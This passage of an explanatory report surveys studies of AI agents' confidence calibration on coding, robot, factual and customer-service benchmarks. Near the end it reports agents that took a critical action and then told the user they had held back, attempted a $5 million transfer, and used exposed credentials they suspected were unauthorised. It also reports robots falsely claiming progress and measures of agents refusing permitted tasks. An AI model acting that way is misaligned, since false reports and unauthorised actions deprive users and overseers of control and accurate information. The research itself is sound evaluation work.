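| Claude Opus 4.5 | After, hunting for bugs | 47% | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) | 0.24 |

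For all three models, the estimates made beforehand discriminated slightly better than the ordinary reviews, although the reviewing agent had more information. None of the individual differences is statistically significant. If the two kinds of estimate were equally good, the earlier one would still do better for all three models about one time in eight by chance.

Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking change distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to the qutebrowser web browser. Before the work began, the estimating agent gave a 45% chance of success and warned that the coding agent might not know the browser engine's exact name for the setting. After reading the finished code, the reviewer found its logic sound and gave an 82% chance of success, but the change failed.

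The reviewers could read files but couldn't run code, because the researchers didn't want them to see the test results. Deployed coding agents can often run tests, and a failed test would give them much better evidence than a second reading. These results therefore apply most directly to work that an agent can't test.

Estimates made during the work were no more useful. Confidence fell between the first and last checkpoints on 71% of tasks for GPT-5.2-Codex and 97% for Claude Opus 4.5. Claude's average estimate dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, which was below its actual success rate. Its confidence fell by 46 points on tasks it went on to solve and by only 38 points on those it failed, so a drop in confidence was not a sign that a run was going wrong. Gemini 3 Pro was an exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 at the first checkpoint to 0.64 at the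 other two.

Telling the reviewer to hunt for bugs gave the best calibration for every model. It also reduced the share of failed tasks that received an estimate of 70% or more, from 72% to 45%. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell by about the same amount on successful work (11 points) as on failed work (12 points), so they became more realistic but no better at identifying failures. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points on failed work and 5 on successful work, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8. This would mean that both got better at telling failures from successes, but with 100 tasks neither difference is statistically significant.

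General pessimism improves calibration only when an agent is overconfident. All three models failed most of these tasks, so lower estimates could easily improve their calibration. The same instruction could worsen the calibration of an agent that is already under-confident, such as Claude Opus 4.7 on GAIA. Even on these tasks, the bug-hunting reviews had worse Brier scores than a constant estimate equal to each model's success rate. Claude scored 0.26 against 0.20 for the constant estimate, and Gemini scored 0.51 against 0.17.

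Asking several models did not solve the problem. Before starting work, the three models agreed for 87% of tasks on whether success was more likely than failure, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. Combining a model's estimates from before and after the work helped a little. Taking the lower of the two reduced GPT-5.2-Codex's calibration error from 0.42 to 0.32, but its AUROC stayed about the same.

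Kaddour and colleagues also used a sample of 25 tasks to check whether models were simply favouring their own work. GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own changes 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini 3 Pro rated GPT's changes 19 points higher than its own. Both models were overconfident about both sets of work. The researchers also cite a 2025 study by Barkan, Black and Sourbut, which found systematic overconfidence in every model asked to predict its success on coding tasks before starting.

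Both this study and Princeton's tested Claude Opus 4.5, with very different results. Its calibration error was 3 points on GAIA and 37 points after an ordinary code review, and its AUROC was 0.80 and 0.55 respectively. The Princeton agent could see the full record of its run, while the code reviewer could not, and the coding tasks were much harder for the model. Either difference could have contributed to the gap, so a good result on one kind of work is weak evidence that a model's confidence will be trustworthy on another.

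### Robots that misjudge their own progress

The newest detailed evidence comes from simulated household robots. The benchmark *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) tested eight models that can process images. Each model controlled a robot through the same 100 tasks, which ranged from waving a hand to finding a mop, cleaning a stain and then sitting down. The eight include recent models but not the companies' strongest, such as GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

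At each step, the model received an image from the robot's viewpoint and a written description of the visible objects. It then reported which parts of the task were complete, whether its last action had made progress, and which parts it expected to complete by the end. It gave a confidence level for each report. It also made a forecast before starting and a final assessment afterwards. The simulator sometimes made actions go wrong without announcing it, to test whether models checked what had happened. For example, the robot might drop an object or a door might fail to open. About half of the 800 runs included at least one such disturbance.

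The confidence here applies to the report rather than to the robot's success. For example, a model that reports with 99% confidence that it failed is right if it did fail. A report about the whole task counted as correct only if it listed exactly the requirements that the robot had met.

| Model | Calibration error before | Calibration error after | AUROC before | AUROC after | AUROC for the last action, all runs | AUROC for the last action, within one run |
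|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 14% | 14% | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 34% | 19% | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35% | 27% | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 26% | 9% | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 34% | 13% | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 49% | 33% | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 55% | 35% | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
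| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 40% | 22% | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.57 |

Every model's confidence was informative both before and after the task, with an AUROC between 0.69 and 0.87. The tasks varied greatly in difficulty, which makes such scores easier to achieve. A user watching a single task has the harder problem of knowing which of the robot's reports to doubt.

Yang and colleagues tested this by comparing correct and incorrect reports within the same run. GPT-6.1 Terra's confidence still separated the two well. When reporting on its last action, Gemini 3.8 Flash did no better than chance, and Claude Haiku 5.5 was close to that level. Most models did better when they reported which parts of the task were complete. Gemini again scored lowest, at 0.56 within a run.

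In one run, the robot had to wash its face and then eat bread, but it picked up an eggplant and ate that. The model reported progress after each action, with 99% and then 96% confidence, and inferred that the robot had eaten the bread. In another run, the robot dropped its mop, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reported with 99% confidence that nothing had changed.

Mistakes like these also distorted the models' expectations for the whole task. From one report to the next, models changed their forecast of which requirements they would meet only 12.5% of the time. When the forecast stayed the same, their confidence in it usually rose after they reported progress, even if the report was false. When the forecast changed alongside a false report of progress, its accuracy fell by an average of 27 points.

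Unlike Kaddour and colleagues' code reviewers, these models generally benefited from seeing the result. All eight had lower calibration error after the task than before it, and five had higher AUROC. This may be because a robot can see whether the bread is still on the floor, whereas a reviewer who can't run the code can only judge whether it looks right. The two studies also measure different things, since assessing a finished task partly means describing the room.

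### Answering or declining

Another kind of test lets a model decline a question instead of asking it for a probability. AA-Omniscience, a factual-knowledge test from the independent firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often a model guesses when it can't answer correctly. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

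Artificial Analysis calls this figure the hallucination rate. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the total of wrong answers and refusals, so it differs from the share of all answers that are wrong. Of every 100 questions that GPT-6.2 Astra failed to answer correctly, it answered 59 wrongly and declined 41. Gemini 4 Argon answered 4 wrongly and declined 96.

Suppose one model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines 20. Its rate is 50%. Another answers 30 correctly, gets 7 wrong and declines 63, for a rate of 10%. The second model gives fewer wrong answers but also half as many right ones, and it may have declined some questions it could have answered. A model that declined everything would have a perfect rate of zero. The rate is therefore informative only alongside the share of questions the model answers correctly.

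The AA-Omniscience hallucination rate doesn't measure calibration, because a model can guess and still be well calibrated. Guesses stated with 10% confidence are perfectly calibrated if 10% of them are right, but AA-Omniscience still counts the wrong ones against the model. A low hallucination rate is closer to a sign of good discrimination, since the model has to treat questions it can answer differently from those it can't. But the rate also depends on how readily the model answers when it is unsure, which can change without any change in its ability to tell those questions apart.

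Google's models performed very differently on the two kinds of test. In the Princeton study, Gemini 3.5 Flash stated near-total confidence, and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the weakest discrimination of the eight models that controlled robots. The two Gemini 4 models, which are newer, are by far the most willing of these four to decline a factual question. Google may have improved this behaviour between generations, or a model may reliably decline obscure questions and still fail to notice a mistake in its own work. Testing Gemini 4 on both kinds of task would show which explanation is right.

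## Why do some models score no better than chance, or worse?

The evidence that any model's confidence is truly worse than chance is weak, and it mostly concerns models from 2024. In Princeton's June 2026 results, all 15 agents have an AUROC above 0.5, the level expected from chance, on GAIA. Four fall below 0.5 on τ-bench, where a few lucky or unlucky runs can change the score a lot. Scores close to 0.5 matter more, because recent and accurate models such as Gemini 3.5 Flash also get them. Measurement faults explain some of these scores. Properties of the models themselves may also contribute, but most of the proposed explanations are still conjectures.

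### What chance means for each measure

An agent that picks its confidence at random has an expected AUROC of 0.5, regardless of its accuracy. The same is true of an agent that always states the same confidence, as long as ties count as half.

The chance level for the Brier score depends on how an agent guesses its confidence and is unaffected by the agent's accuracy. On Princeton's reversed scale, where higher is better, an agent that always states 50% scores exactly 0.75, because every gap between confidence and outcome is 0.5. An agent that picks random numbers between 0% and 100% averages 0.67, and one that picks 0% or 100% by coin flip averages 0.5.

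Nine of the 15 agents on Princeton's dashboard average below 0.75 across GAIA and τ-bench, and two of those average below 0.5. A user would have made better forecasts by ignoring those nine agents' confidence ratings and giving every job a 50% chance of success.

A Brier score below 0.75 and an AUROC below 0.5 indicate different faults. On GAIA, Claude 3 Haiku has a Brier score of only 0.49 but an AUROC of 0.73. Its confidence is far too high, yet it is usually higher for successes than for failures. Gemini 3.5 Flash has a better Brier score, 0.80, but its AUROC of 0.57 means its confidence is only slightly better than chance at separating successes from failures. Overconfidence lowers the Brier score more when an agent fails often, so low Brier scores go with low accuracy. The nine agents with Brier scores below 0.75 each have an average accuracy under 63%, while the other six are all above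 66%.

The harder baseline, a forecast that always states the agent's own average accuracy a, scores 1 − a(1 − a). GPT-5.2 succeeds on 60.3% of its τ-bench runs, so it would score 1 − 0.603 × 0.397 = 0.761 by always stating 60.3%. Princeton gives its actual score as 0.695. Most agents fail this test on GAIA, and the τ-bench results are similar for the seven models that the dashboard names:

| Model | τ-bench accuracy | Brier score if it always stated its average | Actual Brier score |
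|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.1% | 0.853 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.8% | 0.845 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.837 | 0.844 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.8% | 0.798 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.761 | 0.695 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.0% | 0.758 | 0.60 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.837 | 0.380 |

Only GPT-5.5 beats its baseline, and its lead of 0.007 could easily be luck. Claude 3 Haiku has the same baseline because it fails as often as GPT-5.5 succeeds. Haiku would have more than doubled its score by stating 20.5% confidence every time.

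ECE has no fixed chance level. An agent that always states the same confidence can have an ECE anywhere from 0 to 1, depending on how close that number is to its success rate. Over many runs, an agent that picks its confidence at random would have an ECE of about 0.34 if it succeeded 80% of the time and 0.25 if it succeeded half the time. An ECE of 0.25 could come from random ratings or from ratings that perfectly separate an agent's successes from its failures.

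### The agents below 0.5

Princeton reports an AUROC of 0.41 for Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench. Subtracting the GAIA scores from the dashboard's averages gives roughly 0.36, 0.42 and 0.45 for three unnamed agents. The first two succeed on about 30% of runs and the third on about 58%. The three agents are probably GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, the other non-reasoning models from 2024.

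These four are also the least accurate of the 15 agents on τ-bench. If accuracy were unrelated to discrimination, the chance that the four least accurate agents would also have the four lowest AUROCs would be 1 in 1,365. Weak agents' confidence therefore seems less useful on this benchmark. But all the agents attempted the same 26 tasks, so a few misleading tasks could have lowered all four scores.

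The same agents score between 0.72 and 0.76 on GAIA, so their low scores on τ-bench don't come from a general tendency to be more confident about failures.

In March 2026, Princeton's τ-bench page showed five of 13 agents with an AUROC below 0.5. One, with an AUROC of 0.45, was OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which Princeton lists at 72.3% accuracy. In the June results, no agent with an accuracy above 58% has an AUROC below 0.5. Unless o1's accuracy dropped by about 15 points, its AUROC must have risen to at least 0.5, which suggests that its March score was bad luck.

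### Too few successes or failures

AUROC is imprecise when successes or failures are scarce. If an agent's confidence carries no information and there are no ties, the standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured score and 0.5, is

√((S + F + 1) / (12 × S × F))

where S is the number of successes and F the number of failures. For an agent that solves 21 of the 26 τ-bench tasks and fails five, the standard error is about 0.15. Any score between roughly 0.2 and 0.8 is then compatible with pure chance.

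Repeated runs of the same task tend to end the same way, so they add less information than independent runs would. Claude 3 Haiku's results fit 16 successes and 62 failures. Treating all 78 runs as independent gives its score of 0.41 a standard error of 0.08, and counting each task only once gives about 0.15. The score is therefore at most about one standard error below chance.

The lowest score, 0.36, is nearly two standard errors below 0.5 if the runs are independent, but only about one standard error below if each task counts once. Even with independent runs, if all 15 agents had uninformative confidence, at least one would score that low about a third of the time.

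GPT-5.2's results also show how unstable these scores can be. Princeton's page for the model at its highest reasoning setting lists an AUROC of 0.75 on the 26 tasks in March, but the June entry for plain GPT-5.2 lists 0.57. The gap could be due to the different settings or to luck.

GAIA gives more precise results because it has 165 questions. Even so, Gemini 3.5 Flash's score of 0.57 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.46 to 0.68 when each question is counted once. Its confidence on GAIA could therefore be completely uninformative, but it is very unlikely to be as informative as that of Claude Opus 4.5, which scores 0.80.

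### Ties

Language models often state round numbers such as 95% or 100%, so when an agent's confidence on a success is compared with its confidence on a failure, the two are often tied. The rule for ties can then determine whether the agent appears to score below chance. Suppose 40% of an agent's pairs are tied, and the success has the higher confidence in half of the rest. With half credit for ties, its AUROC is 0.5. The formula in Rabanser and colleagues' paper gives no credit for ties, so the agent would score 0.3, even though its confidence is merely uninformative.

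Princeton's methodology page does give half credit for ties. This doesn't prove that the researchers calculated the June scores that way, because the page still shows the faulty consistency formula that they have since replaced. But the scores also suggest half credit. Gemini 3.5 Flash rates nearly all its work close to 100%, which should produce many ties. Without credit for them, it would probably score well below 0.5, but it scores 0.57 on GAIA and 0.52 on τ-bench. The printed formula is therefore unlikely to be why four agents score below 0.5.

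### Wrong answer keys

Wrong answer keys cause some correct, confident work to be marked as failed. Princeton's page describes several faults in the 24 airline tasks left out of the main results. Some answer keys contained the wrong passenger details, and others required actions that airline policy forbids, such as cancelling a flight the customer has no right to cancel. Some task descriptions were ambiguous, and others referred to dates in the past, which made the request impossible.

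The effect on AUROC is easy to calculate if an agent is as confident about wrongly failed work as about its other successes. If g is the share of recorded failures that were really successes, then

measured AUROC = (1 − g) × true AUROC + g × 0.5

At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.2 has an AUROC of 0.62 on all 50 tasks and 0.75 on the 26 sound ones, according to Princeton. For wrong answer keys to explain the whole difference, about half of the model's recorded failures on the full set would have to be correct work that was marked wrong. That is possible, because about two-thirds of those failures came from the faulty tasks.

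But GPT-5.2 is not typical. Across the 13 agents in the March results, removing the faulty tasks raises the average calibration score from 0.54 to 0.68, but the average AUROC only from 0.55 to 0.56. The number of agents with an AUROC below 0.5 rises from three in Princeton's table for the full set to five on the sound tasks, and o1's AUROC falls from 0.50 to 0.45.

Some faulty tasks probably made discrimination look better. An agent that struggles with an ambiguous or impossible request may notice that something is wrong and give its work a low rating. The run then counts as a failure with low confidence, which raises AUROC. Removing the task undoes that increase.

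Wrong keys are also a poor explanation for scores below 0.5. According to the formula, they pull AUROC towards 0.5 but not past it. They could push it below 0.5 only if an agent was more confident about wrongly failed work than about work that passed, as might happen if it was certain it had been right to refuse a forbidden cancellation. But the June scores come from the 26 sound tasks, so the known faults can't have caused them.

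### Confidence bunched near the top

An agent that rates almost all its work at 95% to 100% leaves little room to separate successes from failures. To see how little, suppose an agent uses only two ratings, a high one and a low one. Its AUROC is then

0.5 + (share of failures rated low − share of successes rated low) / 2

By this yardstick, Gemini 3.5 Flash's score of 0.52 on τ-bench is equivalent to giving failures a low rating only 4 percentage points more often than successes. On GAIA, its score of 0.57 is equivalent to a difference of 14 points, compared with 60 points for Claude Opus 4.5.

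Gemini 3.5 Flash's Brier scores are close to those of an agent that is always certain, which is fairly direct evidence that its confidence ratings are bunched near 100%. Claude 3 Haiku's ratings on τ-bench also seem to be bunched, though at a lower level. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 88%. An agent with the same accuracy that always stated 88% would have a Brier score of about 0.38, the same as Claude 3 Haiku's, so in that case Haiku's ratings can't have varied much.

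Bunched confidence ratings bring AUROC towards 0.5, but don't by themselves bring it below 0.5. They can make the ranking depend on small, meaningless differences. If an agent rates its confidence at 95% on one task and 97% on another, it might reverse the two numbers when asked again. Princeton's researchers measure how much an agent's confidence changes between runs of the same task, but they leave the result out of their main scores.

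It is less clear why a model would rate nearly everything so highly. Grading that rewards guessing may encourage this. Calibration and safety have improved noticeably, and Rabanser and colleagues suspect that developers train for them, while discrimination is either harder to train or not yet a target. They can't confirm this because companies keep their training methods secret.

Confidence ratings bunched near the top of the scale don't explain every weak score. Claude Opus 4.7 has an AUROC of only 0.63 on GAIA, but its average confidence there is about 49%. It must either rate wrong answers above correct ones too often or bunch its ratings at a much lower level.

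### Judging one's own work

Most of these studies ask an agent to rate work it has just finished, often with its own reasoning still in view. If the agent found that reasoning good enough to act on, it may find it convincing again. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, coding agents were slightly better at telling success from failure before the work than after it. This fits the explanation, but the differences were not statistically significant.

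A model may also favour its own work. In the same study, GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own code above Gemini 3 Pro's, but Gemini 3 Pro preferred GPT-5.2-Codex's code too.

A model's preference for its own work explains overconfidence better than it explains poor discrimination. If a model adds ten points to every rating of its own work, its calibration changes, but its successes and failures stay in the same order. Discrimination gets worse only if the model adds more points to failures than to successes, or if it raises so many ratings to 100% that successes and failures tie.

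A model could report more confidence in its failures than in its successes if it misunderstood the task. Suppose an agent believes that an airline allows two travel certificates per booking, when the limit is one. It books with two, checks the booking against the same mistaken belief and finds nothing wrong. Checking again can't help unless the agent also rereads the policy.

Researchers could test this by having a second model rate the same work and checking whether the first model's confidence exceeded the second's by more on the first model's failures than on its successes.

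### Failures without error messages

An agent's confidence could be truly reversed if its successful runs looked worse than its failed ones. For example, an airline agent might enter an invalid payment, get an error message, correct the payment and complete the booking. On another run, it might book the wrong flight and get no error message. An agent that judges its work by the number of error messages would be less confident about the successful booking. The Princeton prompts could encourage this, because they ask the agent to consider any errors it encountered.

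Suppose an agent succeeds on seven of ten tasks, and encounters errors during four of those seven but only one of the three it fails. It states 80% confidence if it has seen an error and 95% otherwise. It therefore gives the lower rating to 57% of its successes and 33% of its failures, so its AUROC is 0.38.

Some failures on τ-bench produce no error message. Rabanser and colleagues used a language model to check the airline agents' runs for four kinds of violation: unauthorised changes, wrong amounts, failure to verify the customer's identity and giving in to attempts to get around the policy. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model, and a booking system may accept a wrong amount without an error. An agent that doesn't notice it is breaking a rule has no reason to lower its confidence. On Princeton's dashboard, Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one rule in 64%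 of its runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.5.

Air Canada's chatbot made such an error when it told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. He bought a full-price ticket to a family funeral, but the airline refused the refund because its policy didn't allow claims after travel. A Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay damages. Rabanser and colleagues note that nothing in the chatbot's reply suggested that the information was unreliable.

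Agents can also recover from visible errors. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and most agents lost little or no accuracy. Successful runs can therefore contain many errors that the agent overcame.

This explanation fits the contrast between the two benchmarks. A visible error is more likely to predict failure on GAIA, because an agent that can't open a spreadsheet or find the right web page often can't answer the question. The four agents with an AUROC below 0.5 on τ-bench all score above 0.7 on GAIA, as one would expect if errors predicted failure better there. But GAIA's questions also vary more in difficulty, which makes it easier to give low confidence to the ones that go wrong.

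The idea that recovered errors reverse the ranking is still a conjecture. Researchers could test it directly by making tools fail on purpose and comparing an agent's confidence on tasks it solved with and without those failures. Lower confidence after errors that the agent had fully corrected would support the idea.

Part of the effect could come from the scoring program, which counts errors instead when it can't find a number in the agent's reply. If a weak model often left out the number, the program could have produced a reversed ranking that didn't reflect the model's judgement.

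### When only hidden mistakes remain

A better agent can have worse discrimination because it corrects the mistakes it notices. Suppose an agent makes one mistake on each of 40 out of 100 tasks and notices 20 of the mistakes, but can't fix any. It states low confidence on those 20 tasks and high confidence on the other 80. Its accuracy is 60% and its AUROC is 0.75.

Now suppose a new version detects the same 20 mistakes and fixes them. Its accuracy rises to 80%, but it can't detect any of its remaining 20 failures. It gives all its work high confidence, so its AUROC falls to 0.5. The new version is still more useful, because a user who accepted only the old version's confident work would get 60 correct results out of 80, while a user who accepted everything from the new version would get 80 out of 100.

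If the new version were also slightly less confident on the 20 tasks where it had to fix a mistake, its AUROC would fall to 0.375. An agent could therefore score below chance because it is good at correcting itself.

No study described here tests this explanation directly, but if it is right, discrimination should be worse in the most accurate agents. The GAIA results partly support this. The three most accurate agents have an average AUROC of 0.64, compared with 0.74 for the other twelve. On τ-bench, the pattern is reversed. The five most accurate agents average about 0.64, and the four least accurate about 0.41. Hidden mistakes may therefore contribute to the recent decline on GAIA, but they can't account for the weak models' scores on τ-bench.

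They are also unlikely to fully explain Gemini 3.5 Flash's poor discrimination. In Princeton's results, Gemini 3.1 Pro is only three percentage points less accurate than Flash on GAIA, but its AUROC is 0.72 compared with Flash's 0.57. Because their accuracy is so similar, the difference in AUROC probably has more to do with how readily each model expresses doubt, or how well it spots the mistakes it can't fix.

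## What would a well-calibrated agent need to do?

In the narrow sense, a well-calibrated agent only needs to state confidence percentages that match how often it succeeds. To be useful, it would also need to be more confident in good runs of a task than in bad ones, and to act on that confidence by checking, asking, declining or handing the task over. Some frontier agents already state fairly accurate percentages on some kinds of work, but the other two abilities are much less developed. In a 2026 test of 17 models, the best model both acted when it should and stopped when it should on only 59.5% of paired tasks.

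### Percentages that hold for each kind of work

An agent's confidence has to be calibrated for each kind of work that a user treats separately. Suppose an airline agent handles equal numbers of seat changes and refunds, and gives every task an 80% chance of success. It succeeds on 95% of the seat changes and 65% of the refunds, so it is perfectly calibrated overall. But a manager who relies on the 80% figure when approving refunds will approve too many bad ones, because 35% of them are wrong rather than the expected 20%.

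No agent described so far has shown this. Claude Opus 4.5's calibration error was 3 points on GAIA but 37 points in code review. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) tested GPT-5.1 with three confidence prompts on five sets of web and household tasks. The model was overconfident in all 15 combinations, with calibration errors of 24 to 66 points.

Very high confidence is also hard to verify. If an agent rates 300 jobs at 99% and succeeds on all of them, its true failure rate could still be 1%, because an agent with that failure rate has a one-in-twenty chance of succeeding on all 300. Testing a claim of 99.9% the same way takes about 3,000 jobs.

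### Telling two runs of the same task apart

Suppose an agent attempts an easy task five times and succeeds four times, then attempts a hard task five times and succeeds once. If it states 80% confidence on every run of the easy task and 20% on every run of the hard one, its calibration is perfect, and its AUROC over the ten runs is 0.80, the same as Claude Opus 4.5's on GAIA. But its confidence can't be used to identify which run of the easy task failed, because it was the same on all five.

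Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, separates the abilities that a single AUROC combines. Pooled AUROC compares all successes with all failures, as Princeton's scores do. Between-task AUROC replaces each run's confidence with the average for its task, so it measures only how well the agent recognises difficulty. Within-task AUROC compares successful and failed runs of the same task. The agent in the example has a within-task AUROC of 0.5.

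An agent that recognises difficult tasks can help a user decide which ones to give to someone else. Deciding whether to accept a particular result or try again requires within-task discrimination, the ability to tell successful from failed attempts at the same task. If an agent's failures are random, task difficulty does not help predict them.

The length of a run can also inflate AUROC. Failed runs often take more steps, so an agent whose confidence drops with every step will appear to predict its failures. When Matsnev scored GPT-5.1's runs by their number of steps instead of the model's stated confidence, the AUROC was 0.96 to 0.99 on simulated household tasks. Hathidara therefore also compares runs at the same step, and separately examines the first three steps, when the step count gives little information about the outcome.

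### Training an agent on its own outcomes

Hathidara tried to teach these abilities to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small, openly available model. The main experiment used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as putting a clean mug on a desk. At every step, the agent chose an action and stated the probability that the whole run would succeed.

The agent attempted each task six times. Each confidence it stated during a run earned a reward of 1 minus its Brier score, calculated against the run's final outcome. The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compared each run with the average of the six and made the model more likely to repeat whatever had led to above-average success or above-average confidence rewards. Training lasted 120 rounds of four tasks each.

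Hathidara tested four versions of the confidence reward, each with a small extra term to influence how the agent spread its ratings:

| Measure on ALFWorld | Before training | After training, range of four versions |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that succeed | 20.1% | 18.9–20.3% |
| Calibration error, all steps | 0.42 | 0.05–0.12 |
| Pooled AUROC, first three steps | 0.69 | 0.74–0.79 |
| Between-task AUROC, first three steps | 0.83 | 0.85–0.90 |
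| Within-task AUROC, first three steps | 0.61 | 0.59–0.66 |
| Success rate of the 10% most confident early steps | 49% | 56–66% |

Most of the fall in calibration error came from the agent learning how rarely it succeeds, as Hathidara acknowledges. Before training, its average confidence was 47.5%, although only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful runs. Training lowered that average to between 8% and 16%. An agent that always stated 5.7% would have a Brier score of 0.054, and the trained agents scored between 0.044 and 0.054.

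The trained agents got better at ranking their work, but mainly by recognising hard tasks sooner. They did not get measurably better at telling successful runs from failed runs of the same task, and no version met the target Hathidara had set for this in advance. The test was weak because only 15 to 20 tasks had both successful and failed runs.

The reward may explain this result. If all six runs of a task fail, the agent learns from every step to expect failure on that task. It can learn what distinguishes a good run only when some runs succeed and others fail, and even then all six start from the same situation. Hathidara concludes that better within-task discrimination needs a training signal that contrasts runs of the same task.

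A second experiment, on text-based games, was more encouraging. Within-task AUROC rose by 0.27 at the first step and by 0.07 over the first three steps, but there was no gain over the whole run. A version of the model twice as large also improved on ALFWorld, where its pooled AUROC rose from 0.70 to 0.73. These small models fail most of their tasks, so the results show what training can change but not what frontier agents can already do.

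### When the probability is high enough to act

How much confidence an agent needs depends on the stakes. Let p be the probability that its work is right, b the gain if it is right and c the loss if it is wrong. If declining costs nothing, the agent should act when its expected gain is positive:

pb − (1 − p)c > 0, which means p > c/(b + c)

Suppose a correct refund saves a company $10 of staff time and a wrong one costs it $90. The loss is nine times the gain, so the agent should issue a refund only when it is more than 90% confident that the refund is correct. At 80% confidence, the company's expected loss is $10 per refund (0.8 × $10 − 0.2 × $90). At 95%, its expected gain is $5.

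The four invented agents from the section on testing confidence each succeed on seven of ten tasks. If they follow this rule, their results differ greatly:

| Agent | Confidence on successes / failures | Result if an error costs $10 (act above 50%) | Result if an error costs $90 (act above 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% / 70% | +$40 | $0 |
| B | 95% / 30% | +$70 | +$70 |
| C | 95% / 95% | +$40 | −$200 |
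| D | 80% / 95% | +$40 | −$270 |

When errors cost little, agents A, C and D act on everything and earn the same amount. When errors cost a lot, agent A avoids a loss because it is well calibrated, but only agent B makes money, because it can tell when it is likely to be wrong.

Real agents would have to decline most work at these stakes. If we again assume that an agent's confidence follows one bell curve for successes and another for failures, and that the user has corrected its percentages, Claude Opus 4.5 could act on about 20% of GAIA questions and would get about 94% of those right. Gemini 3.5 Flash is more accurate overall, at 79%, but its confidence is so uninformative that it could act on almost none of the questions.

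Declining often causes a loss too, for example when a customer gives up. If that loss is d, the threshold falls to (c − d)/(b + c). A $10 loss from declining would lower the refund threshold from 90% to 80%.

An agent that can request a check has a third option besides acting and declining. Suppose a supervisor can always tell whether a refund is right, each check costs $2, and declining still costs nothing. A check is worth paying for when both the expected gain from correct work, pb, and the expected loss from an error, (1 − p)c, exceed $2. The agent should therefore decline below 20% confidence, request a check between 20% and about 98%, and act alone only above that. At this price, checking makes the agent useful at many confidence levels where acting alone would lose money on average.

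### Recognising a problem and stopping

An agent can recognise that it should stop and still carry on. Chen and colleagues gave a GPT-5.5 agent 64 command-line tasks that nobody could properly complete, because something was missing, the instructions conflicted or a problem emerged along the way. The agent identified the obstacle in 54 tasks (84.4%) but responded correctly in only 26 (40.6%). To respond correctly, it had to formally abandon the task, give the right reason and not invent a result. In some of the 28 runs where it identified the obstacle but didn't respond correctly, it may have failed only on a formality, so the gap doesn't measure exactly how often the agent ignored what it knew.

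Chen and colleagues connect this gap to a 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's investigation, an agent acknowledged that using some exposed credentials might be unauthorised, but the activity continued.

Testing only impossible tasks would reward an agent that refuses everything. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should complete one task in each pair, while the other contains a single change that means it should decline or ask for clarification. An agent that always acts or always refuses fails every pair, and one that decides at random whether to act can pass at most a quarter.

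Gemini 3.1 Pro handled both versions correctly in 59.5% of pairs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 59.4%, the best results among the 17 models. Gemini completed 90.5% of the tasks it should have completed, compared with 76.5% for Claude, but held back on 65.4% of the others, compared with Claude's 79.0%. On average, the models were right 80.6% of the time when they should have acted and 59.1% when they should not have.

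Under the decision rule, an agent should be more cautious when an error would do more damage. Liu and colleagues found almost no such difference in how agents behaved. On the task versions where agents should hold back, the agents refused 63% of the time if the task involved changing records or sending something, and 62% if it only involved reporting information.

Besides good judgement, an agent also needs to raise its doubts before it acts. Seven models cancelled a customer's flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. In 2.6% of the runs that called for restraint, the agent took the critical action and then told the user it had held back. Three models tried to send a $5 million bank transfer, which failed only because the simulated account didn't have enough money. An agent that reports its doubts only at the end of a run, as in the Princeton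 study, can't prevent this kind of harm.

Many of these agents already had the evidence they needed to stop. When a problem became apparent only during the run, 74% of the failures to stop happened after a tool had returned the relevant information. Chen and colleagues also found that such late obstacles were the hardest for agents. Their search for a better scaffold improved results on the tasks used in the search. But on 11 new retail tasks with hidden obstacles, the agent did not correctly abandon any task with either the original scaffold or the improved ones.

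Asking an agent to reconsider sometimes helps. With one of the improved scaffolds, a single neutral challenge led the retail agent to correct 58% of its wrong judgements about whether a task was possible and to abandon only 2.5% of its correct ones. The same approach corrected none of the command-line agent's failures, although Chen and colleagues defined success more strictly there.

### Asking when the request is unclear

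Low confidence can mean that a task is hard or that the user left something out. An agent told to "find a shirt" may be very good at shopping and still not know which colour or size the user wants. Trying harder won't supply those details, so the agent may need to ask the user.

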